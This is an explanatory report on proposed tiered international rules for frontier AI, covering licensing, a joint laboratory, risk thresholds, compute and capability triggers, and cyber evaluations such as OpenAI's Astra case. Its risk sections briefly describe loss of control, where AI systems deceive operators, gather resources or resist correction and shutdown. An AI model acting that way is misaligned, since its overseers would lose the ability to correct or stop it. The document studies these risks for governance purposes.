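# Tiered international rules for frontier AI: standards, licensing and joint laboratories

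## Why an international system with tiers has been proposed

A tiered international regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed set of shared rules that would restrict AI systems more tightly the more danger they pose to people around the world. National governments would regulate low-risk systems as they chose. Developers of riskier systems would need a licence, and only a laboratory run jointly by several states could build the riskiest systems the world was prepared to tolerate. Nobody could build anything more dangerous until safety methods had improved enough. No such regime is in force. The fullest version is in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada.

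### Frontier AI and its risks

The proposal mainly targets frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems in this category change quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Developers train such a system by using computers to process large data sets and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

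A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so if a thief copies the weights or a company publishes them, the government that regulates the developer could lose control of the system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an organisation that has trained one capable model can run many copies at once.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues focus on two dangers. Misuse, which they call weaponization, is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as engineering a new pathogen or attacking the computer systems behind critical infrastructure. Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Such a system might deceive its operators or gather resources for itself. Their CIGI paper gives no probability for either danger. They concede that the extreme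 outcomes may seem unlikely and that their timing is highly uncertain, but argue for early action because those outcomes would be so bad.

### Why one country's rules may not protect its citizens

Local and national authorities can handle many of the problems that AI creates. A biased hiring tool, for example, harms people where employers use it, and that country's law applies to those employers. But pathogens and malware can spread across borders. Even if a country required its developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models, and they all complied, its citizens would still be exposed to a pathogen that someone abroad designed with a foreign model, because the law would not apply to the foreign developer. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI "even within states".

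Competition between countries makes the problem worse. A state that regulates strictly bears the burden alone, while everyone benefits from the added safety, including rivals with laxer rules. Opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and Ho and colleagues expect that pressure to grow as the technology improves. Companies can also move to wherever the rules are weakest, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. These pressures create race dynamics, in which competitors cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. Any one government would struggle to stop this through its own restraint.

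As training costs fall, international rules need to cover more countries. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. A rule that bound only the handful of countries with frontier developers would then cover a shrinking share of the actors able to build such a model.

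Ho and colleagues think an international governance body may be valuable if advanced AI poses misuse and accident risks of global scope and individual states' technical defences cannot contain them. Someone who doubts the second condition could prefer spending on vaccines and network security to a treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that AI will help defenders too, but that defence may not keep pace with attack, and that some defences, such as mass surveillance, might carry global risks of their own. There is not yet enough experience to settle this disagreement. Even if both conditions hold, and states therefore need to cooperate in some way, it remains open whether they should use licences, a joint laboratory or a ban.

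### Why a uniform rule would fit badly

Billions of people use AI every day, unlike nuclear materials or aircraft. A single global rule would either impose outside safety tests and security audits on translation software or do almost nothing about a system that could help to design a pathogen. Ho and colleagues therefore want an international body to focus on the advanced systems that pose significant global risks, though they expect distinguishing those systems from the rest to be difficult.

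Tiers draw several such lines. The CIGI paper proposes that restrictions be proportional to a system's risk, which it defines as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. In a hypothetical example, a system with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, while a system with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing ten people has an expected toll of one. Under this principle, an unlikely catastrophe can justify heavier restrictions than a frequent failure that does limited harm.

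The European Union's AI Act already imposes stricter rules on higher-risk applications and bans some, including social scoring, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes. The CIGI tiers are based on a narrower criterion, risk to public safety on a global scale. A social scoring system could be illegal in Europe and still belong in the lowest CIGI tier, because it harms rights at home without threatening the safety of people elsewhere.

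### The four CIGI tiers

Cass-Beggs and colleagues place the tiers inside a larger legal structure. States would first sign a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. The tiers would be part of an early protocol on public safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give this protocol priority because the harm could be catastrophic and might become possible within a few years, and because states share an interest in avoiding it, while they may not share one on questions such as how to distribute AI's economic gains.

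| Tier | Assessed risk to global public safety | International restriction |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | None. Governments may regulate or not as they wish, though shared liability rules may still apply. |
| Two | Manageable | All who develop or use the system need a licence that meets common global standards. |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system. |
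| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety and control measures bring the risk down to a tolerable level. |

A risk tolerance threshold is the level of risk at which a system moves from one tier to the next. The tier names can be misleading, since a "tolerable" system is more dangerous than a "manageable" one.

In tier two, national authorities could issue the licences. An applicant might have to pass a safety evaluation by an independent third party and show that its cybersecurity could protect the model weights from determined attackers. The scheme also covers users and compute providers, the companies that supply computing power. Read literally, it would include an ordinary business that relied on a tier-two system, so a great deal of money would depend on where the council drew the boundary between tiers one and two.

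Tier three is meant to remove race dynamics. If only one institution may build a class of system, no competitor can gain by building it faster and less carefully. Tier four prohibits a system until safety methods improve enough. States have a duty to allow no system of unacceptable risk within their "sphere of effective control" unless the international community authorises it. This duty covers systems built by private companies as well as government programmes.

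The scheme tries to have political bodies decide how much risk to accept and scientists assess how much risk a given system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues hope that tiers will direct public debate towards the political question. The two questions are harder to separate in practice. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that methods for assessing AI risk are in their infancy, and where experts disagree, they want regulators to rely on the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range. This gives developers a reason to improve the science, since better evidence could move their systems to a lower tier. But the choice of what counts as a reasonable range could also decide a system's tier, and that choice involves weighing a missed danger against a lost benefit.

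Another proposed principle is that the world should accept a global risk only if the global benefits sufficiently justify it. A system in tier three would therefore need enough global benefit to justify its risk, even if that risk were below the prohibited level.

### The five bodies

The protocol would rely on a council, a commission, an agency, a laboratory and an adjudicator, either new or adapted from existing organisations. An imagined case, in which a company plans a model more capable than any before it, illustrates how they would divide the work.

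The commission, a scientific body, would estimate the risk of models of that type from capability tests and proxies such as training compute, and would revise its estimates as the technology and safety methods changed. The council, a political body, would already have set risk tolerance thresholds on the commission's advice. The estimates and thresholds together would determine the tier.

If the model fell in tier two, the company would apply to a licensing body in its own country. The agency would set the common standards, accredit the national licensing bodies, and monitor whether states and firms complied. In a country without a licensing body, the agency could license and audit companies directly. If the model fell in tier three, the company could not build it. Only the laboratory's computing facility could train models above the limit for licensed development, and the council would have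 to authorise that work on the agency's recommendation. The laboratory would also conduct safety research for the rest of the world.

The adjudicator would hear disputes between states, and cases from countries whose own law was inadequate, for example on liability. It would recommend remedies and penalties to the council, while the agency would recommend enforcement measures to member states. Neither would have forces or sanctions of its own, so enforcement would depend on how willing governments were to apply the penalties.

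### Light and heavy versions of the same structure

Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the design against two opposite futures. In one, AI capabilities advance more slowly than expected while researchers make breakthroughs in safety and control. Few if any systems could then cause a global catastrophe, and national governments would regulate most AI. International rules would cover only a few matters, such as cybersecurity for the most powerful models and a ban on openly releasing models that could cause widespread harm. The joint laboratory would have little or no exclusive work, and tier four would be empty.

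In the other future, capabilities advance rapidly and nobody has a reliable way to control the systems. The licensing regime would have to stop participants from producing dangerous models and stop outsiders from getting the computing power to build them. Many of the most advanced systems would be too dangerous for individual companies or governments to build, so the joint laboratory would build them. Even the laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could, because they might escape human control.

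The institutions and the four tiers are the same in both futures. Only the number of systems in each tier differs, so the authors consider the structure useful under uncertainty. A safety breakthrough would move systems into lower tiers, while cheaper computing or more efficient algorithms would let more actors build dangerous systems.

Each scenario changes both the pace of capabilities and the progress of control methods, but the two could diverge. If capabilities advanced quickly and control methods kept up, many very powerful systems might need only a licence, because the tiers are based on risk, not capability. If capabilities advanced slowly but control methods stalled, the regime could gradually impose heavy restrictions over a decade, without a crisis to build support for them.

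The institutions would also have to do the most in the rapid scenario, when there would be the least time to build them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want to set them up early because governments that first confront the problem in a crisis may adopt ill-considered measures. The drawback is that states would have to negotiate and fund institutions that would be largely idle in the slow scenario. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary and the four tiers illustrative. They also say that much of the technology for monitoring computing power around the world is not yet ready for use, and they ask whether anyone can obtain adequate safety assurance for a technology without precedent.

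### Other ways to divide the work

A year before the CIGI paper, Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four possible institutions. They did not arrange these institutions into a tiered regime or claim that their grouping was the most promising.

| Institution in Ho and colleagues | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research to draw on; political interference |
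| Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Slow standard-setting in a fast-moving field; persuading states to take part |
| Frontier AI Collaborative, to develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading technology that also has dangerous uses |
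| AI Safety Project, to conduct safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from those companies |

The CIGI commission and agency correspond closely to the first two rows. The CIGI laboratory combines tasks from the last two rows and adds an exclusive right to build certain systems, which neither the Collaborative nor the Safety Project would have. That right is the most demanding part of the tiered scheme, because states would have to give up building those systems themselves as well as support a new institution.

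The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, doubts that any single institution can govern AI. It expects a "regime complex" instead, meaning a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none with authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, scientific panels, development banks and coalitions of cities. The Carnegie paper gives three reasons why this pattern suits AI. Different bodies can work at the same time on tasks as varied as scientific assessment and military restraint. Membership can vary by issue, so a few like-minded states can proceed when universal agreement is out of reach. Cooperation can also begin with non-binding commitments, without waiting for treaties that take years to negotiate and ratify.

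The same paper names two drawbacks. Without a central authority, the bodies may duplicate one another's work and leave gaps between them. Dissatisfied states can also forum shop, turning to whichever body suits them or founding a rival one.

Part of the CIGI design is compatible with a regime complex. The design allows for existing organisations, and its separate protocols let states agree on one subject at a time. Tiers one and two could function within a regime complex if the licensing bodies recognised common standards. Tiers three and four could not easily do so, because a prohibition fails if a developer can get permission from a competing institution. The Carnegie argument is therefore strongest against those two tiers. However, it concerns what states are likely to accept, and does not refute the claim that some systems may be too dangerous for anything less than a universal rule.

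### Where diplomacy stands

The CIGI proposal is separate from an existing treaty with a similar name, the framework convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a regional organisation of 46 states. The Council launched negotiations in 2022 to produce the first binding international treaty on AI, according to the Global Public Policy Institute's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). Each country can decide how the convention applies to private companies.

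In late 2026, governments were still debating whether to have international oversight of AI at all. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. US President Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for advanced AI. The US treasury secretary told reporters that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

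Negotiations over autonomous weapons are a direct, though narrower, test of whether states will accept binding limits on AI. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists there said that most countries supported work towards a new treaty. They accused military powers, including Russia and the United States, of blocking stronger language.

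## How a system is assigned to a tier

To place an AI system in a tier, a regulator needs an estimate of the system's risk and a boundary to compare it with. The CIGI scheme gives no figure for either, only labels that run from "negligible" to "unacceptable". Companies and governments that already sort AI systems by danger mostly rely on something easier to observe than risk itself, such as the amount of computing used in training or the model's performance on a test.

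### Risk and "reasonably practicable"

Cass-Beggs and colleagues multiply likelihood by severity, which is the usual definition of risk in safety engineering. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes risk from hazard in its guidance for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as asbestos dust. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. A model's ability to write malware is a hazard. To assess the risk, a regulator would also need to know how many people would try to use the malware, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do.

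Multiplying the probability of an accident by its consequences can hide important differences. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) calculates overall risk by adding up these products for all possible accidents, but warns that both numbers are often so uncertain that it is more useful to look at them separately. A one-in-a-million annual chance of a billion deaths has the same expected toll as a danger that kills 1,000 people every year, but a government could reasonably treat the two differently.

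Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that safety might be adequate when catastrophic risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a phrase from British safety law. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its expected benefit. The larger the risk, the further the cost can exceed the benefit before the employer may refuse.

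ALARP would make developers keep reducing a risk after their system had qualified for a tier, but it does not define the boundaries between tiers. HSE inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have none, as is often the case with frontier AI, and inspectors then have to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it from first principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of new monitoring at OpenAI at about 20%. OpenAI would struggle to call that cost grossly disproportionate if the monitoring made a catastrophe appreciably less likely, but a regulator would first need to know how much risk the monitoring removed.

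### Boundaries without numbers

Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments could look to other dangerous industries when they set the boundaries. In nuclear power, they say, the chance of severe core damage must typically stay below one in 10,000 a year. The IAEA advisers they cite call this figure a target for existing plants and state that their principles are not regulatory requirements. The advisers think a goal ten times stricter is achievable for future plants. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, puts the limit for American plants at a one-in-a-million annual risk of meltdown, which is 100 times stricter than the target for existing plants.

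The nuclear target would also be hard to apply to AI because it concerns a less severe event. If 400 reactors ran at the one-in-10,000 level, the world could expect severe core damage once every 25 years. Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, and the IAEA advisers think further protective measures could make a large release of radiation at least ten times less likely. Few governments would accept an AI disaster every 25 years that killed millions of people. Under the CIGI formula, an event 1,000 times as deadly would have to be 1,000 times less likely to count as the same risk.

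### A worked example

The boundaries and estimates in this example are illustrative and do not come from CIGI. Suppose the council defined a catastrophe as an event that kills a million people, and sorted systems by the probability of causing one in a given year. A system with a probability below one in a million would be in tier one. Tier two would run from one in a million to one in 100,000, and tier three from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Anything more dangerous would be in tier four. Suppose also that five research groups assessed the same planned system and disagreed.

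| Estimated chance of catastrophe per year | Expected deaths per year | Tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | One | No international restriction |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.5 | One | No international restriction |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | Two | Licence |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Three | Joint laboratory only |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Four | Prohibited |

The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, so the same system could be free of international rules or illegal everywhere, depending on which estimate the council uses. Under the median estimate, a company could build it with a licence. If the council strictly followed CIGI's precautionary rule and relied on the most conservative reasonable estimate, it would prohibit the system. A simple average would also lead it to prohibit the system, because the average is about one in 4,900 and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate.

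If the commission discarded the one-in-1,000 estimate because its method was unsound, the highest remaining estimate would be one in 50,000, and the joint laboratory could build the system. The developer would therefore have a strong incentive to pay for research that might discredit the highest estimate, and opponents would have an equally strong incentive to produce a high one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write only that conservative estimates should "inform" decisions, so the council could give less weight to an outlier, but this would make its decisions harder for developers to predict.

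Real experts may give much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year, or 20 times the highest estimate in the example. However, the experts were judging whole categories of risk rather than single systems, and their examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, a much lower threshold than a million deaths.

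A separate risk limit for each system does not account for their combined risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that society accepts risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns one company's procedures at a time. If 50 licensed systems each had a one-in-200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, their combined risk would be about one in 4,000, which is above the level at which a single system in the example would be illegal.

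### Training compute as a trigger

The European Union's AI Act avoids these estimates by starting from training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a regulator can act before a dangerous model exists. Caputo and colleagues recommend using compute, data and model design to forecast a system's abilities and assign it a preliminary tier. The developer could then protect the model weights from theft during training.

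The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could match it with an eighth of the compute, well below the EU threshold. The EU could lower the threshold, but the threshold would then cover a growing number of smaller developers.

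More training compute does not always produce a more capable model, even within one company. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable, but Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, a later stage that improves a model's reasoning and behaviour. A regulator that ranked the two models by training compute alone would have put stricter rules on the weaker one.

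A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power its user gives it to run. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents tried to break into a simulated corporate network. Performance improved by up to 59% when the testers let the agents process 100 million tokens, or small pieces of text, instead of 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. Training compute would be the same in both cases, so it is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding how dangerous they are.

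### Capability thresholds

Many developers set capability thresholds, which are specific dangerous abilities that trigger stricter rules when testers find them in a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its safeguards, sets two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

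Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with producing known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with producing novel ones.

These thresholds describe hazards in HSE's sense and measure risk only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds. A risk threshold might say that a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a rule has a clearer justification than a capability threshold, but evaluators cannot yet apply it reliably. The paper recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. If risk estimates improve, companies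 could use risk thresholds more directly.

Developers have generally not supplied the numbers this approach requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 0% for fully quantifying its risk tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gave no acceptable probability for any specific risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes the phrase "meaningful uplift", which developers use for the help AI might give to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase describes a real concern, but regulators could not enforce it consistently without a number.

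"Uplift" also depends on what a model is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many developers assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Suppose a new model helps a novice make a toxin slightly more easily than existing models do, but much more easily than an internet search does. A developer could report a small increase in risk by comparing it with existing models, or a large one by comparing it with an internet search. If every developer used rival models as the baseline, each could report a small increase while the total danger kept growing.

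Definitions also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model could cause, whereas OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold because it had dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, although it continued to test for cyber abilities. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

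### What tests can measure

An international regulator could require every developer to use the same thresholds, but it would also need tests that gave consistent results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes making thresholds specific enough for separate evaluators with the same resources to reach the same finding. Small differences in procedure can lead evaluators to different findings. On CyberGym, a test that asks models to exploit real software flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks with OpenAI's own test set-up. Anterola and colleagues list a best success rate of about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks.

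Tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a popular set of cybersecurity exercises, because models already scored about 93%. Two models could both score that high even if one were far more dangerous in practice. They preferred the simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, although it had a smaller token budget than later models. The average alone can hide differences between models. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

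Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes the full attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They would fix the token budget, the test set-up and the number of attempts in advance. With only ten attempts, however, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

A low score can also understate a model's ability, because testers may not have found the best way to use the model. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat capability test results as lower bounds. They add that models can have "jagged" abilities, performing well on one dangerous task and badly on a similar one, so a test may miss a dangerous task that the model can do.

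### Sorting systems by their properties

The Future of Life Institute proposes a more general basis for tiers, counting how many of three properties a system is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks or complex actions in the world without much human oversight. Generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. Assignment to the highest tier depends on compute instead.

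| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
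| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The institute puts AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in tier one because it is highly competent at a narrow task. It puts OpenAI's o3, a general model with expert-level reasoning, in tier two. These tiers do not correspond to CIGI's. Under the institute's scheme, a company could build a tier-three system if its national authority approved the plan, whereas CIGI's third tier is open only to the joint laboratory.

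This approach would still work if developers learned to train powerful models with much less compute, at least below tier four. It also focuses on loss of control, since a system that combines all three properties would be harder to supervise or replace. But it is less suited to misuse. A narrow model that designed dangerous pathogens at expert level would be strong only in intelligence, so it would be in tier one and its developer would face no requirements before training. CIGI's formula could put the same model in tier three or four, because the formula depends partly on how many people the model could help to kill.

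Someone would also have to decide what counts as "strong", and a system's rating could change after training. Developers can add tools and software that let a model plan and act for longer, so a system with weak autonomy at release might later be highly autonomous. At tier three, the institute would require a mathematical proof that a system remains controllable and will never resist being turned off. The institute says such proofs for powerful AI may soon be possible. Until they are, this requirement would in practice prohibit developers from deploying any tier-three system.

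### From capabilities to expected harm

Some researchers are trying to connect test results to risk estimates, so that regulators would not have to choose between them. For each type of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a successful attempt. They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference.

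Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The annual damage is $100 million. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, damage rises to $600 million, so the model adds $500 million. If the developer's access restrictions cut criminals' use of the model to a tenth, the added damage falls to about $50 million.

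The same model can pose very different risks depending on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, to keep the added harm from a model able to complete the simulated network attack below $1 billion a year, its effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. They stress that this figure depends on their own assumptions and should serve as a target for auditors to check. They also tried to apply the method to biological weapons, where the potential death toll is much higher, but found too little evidence to support an estimate.

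*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to handle the uncertainty. Experts estimate how a given test score would change each factor in the calculation. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a distribution of possible risks. A regulator could apply CIGI's precautionary rule to that distribution by choosing, for example, the level of risk that the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The decision would then depend less on one group's extreme estimate, though it would still depend on which experts took part.

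### The Oxford meeting on risk tiers

Caputo and colleagues report on a 2025 meeting where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to prepare a common standard for risk tiers. The resulting memo recommends that risk managers estimate likelihood and severity in numbers where possible. Otherwise, they should describe a set of harmful scenarios and judge how close a system comes to making them real. They should use capability tiers only when even scenarios are impractical.

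Cybersecurity is a good candidate for numerical tiers because companies and governments already record attacks. Minor AI-enabled attacks will also probably occur before major ones, which would give researchers data to improve their estimates. Loss of control is harder to quantify because its outcomes vary so much. This is a serious limitation for the CIGI scheme, since loss of control is one of the two dangers it is meant to prevent.

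The memo also recommends safety buffers that grow with the risk, so that measurement error does not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. In the worked example, the council might require a tenfold margin below the tier-four boundary. Any system with an estimated annual risk above one in 100,000 would then be in tier four, including the one assessed at one in 50,000, and tier three would be empty. If the council also used the most conservative estimate, it would be allowing for the same uncertainty twice and would have to account for that.

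Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify systems repeatedly, from before training until after release. A released model could move to a higher tier if someone discovered a new way around its safeguards, or if a skilled terrorist group emerged. CIGI would weigh a system's global benefits against its global risks, but Caputo and colleagues recommend that tiers focus on harm for now, because benefits are even harder to measure than harm. A regulator may be able to estimate how a model affects the success rate of cyberattacks, but would struggle to predict whether the model will help cure a disease.

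### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a level in the company's own classification rather than an international tier. OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This resembles CIGI's precautionary rule, since OpenAI acted on the more worrying possibility while it gathered evidence.

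On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. Two days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and reported significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Under OpenAI's framework, then, the Critical designation required the company to add safeguards but did not require it to stop.

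CIGI's scheme could have put Astra in any of several tiers. If the commission had concluded that the safeguards made a global catastrophe very unlikely, Astra could have been in tier two, and OpenAI could have released it with a licence. If the commission had doubted that the safeguards would hold against determined attackers, or that OpenAI could protect the weights from theft, it might have put Astra in tier three or four, and OpenAI would have been unable to build the model at all. The Critical designation does not determine the tier, because it describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, not how likely a disaster is or how many people might die.

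An international body would also need a definition that companies could not change, because a company that writes its own thresholds can relax them when complying becomes expensive. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, while it was still assessing Astra. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There may be good reasons to update an old safety document.

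The use of Astra changed soon after its release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's safety documentation to cover "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. A tier based on a conversation with a user might not suit an agent that runs continuously, even with the same underlying model. Under the Oxford memo's advice to classify systems repeatedly, such a change would call for a new assessment.

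### How regulators grade the largest banks

Finance already has a graded international regime of this kind. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets an extra capital requirement for banks whose failure could damage the global economy. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that can absorb a bank's losses. The committee scores each bank to decide how much extra capital it needs.

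The score has five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border activity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. These contain 13 indicators, such as the value of payments the bank handles. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and express the result in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

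| Bucket | Score in basis points | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

A hypothetical bank scores 300 for size, 250 for connections, 350 for complexity, 200 for cross-border activity and 400 for services that are hard to replace. Its average is 300, which puts it in bucket two. With $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how likely they are to lose value), it needs $15 billion in extra capital. If it grows until its score reaches 330, the requirement rises to $20 billion. The committee left the highest bucket empty at first to discourage banks from growing into it.

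The Basel score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Regulators then require more capital from the most important banks to make their failure less likely. An AI regulator could similarly require stricter security for the models that could do the most harm, without having to estimate very small probabilities. It would still need a good measure of the potential harm.

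That measure is much easier to obtain for banks. Their loans, payments and debts are measured in money, and the law requires them to keep accounts that auditors can check. Regulators have also studied many past bank failures and financial crises, whereas nobody has observed a global catastrophe caused by AI. A bank's importance usually changes slowly enough for an annual score, but AI capabilities can change within months. In the simulated network attack, the models released in February 2026 never completed the full sequence, and one released in April did so in six of ten attempts.

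Even with good data, banks can manipulate their scores. Some reduce certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year to prevent this. An AI developer could similarly stop training just below a compute threshold and improve the model by other means.

The bank score is also relative. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, their scores would stay the same. A relative AI threshold, such as one that covered the ten models with the most training compute, would not become outdated as training grew cheaper. But the rules would stop covering a dangerous model once ten others had used more training compute, even though the model could do as much harm as before.

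## How shared international standards are made and take effect

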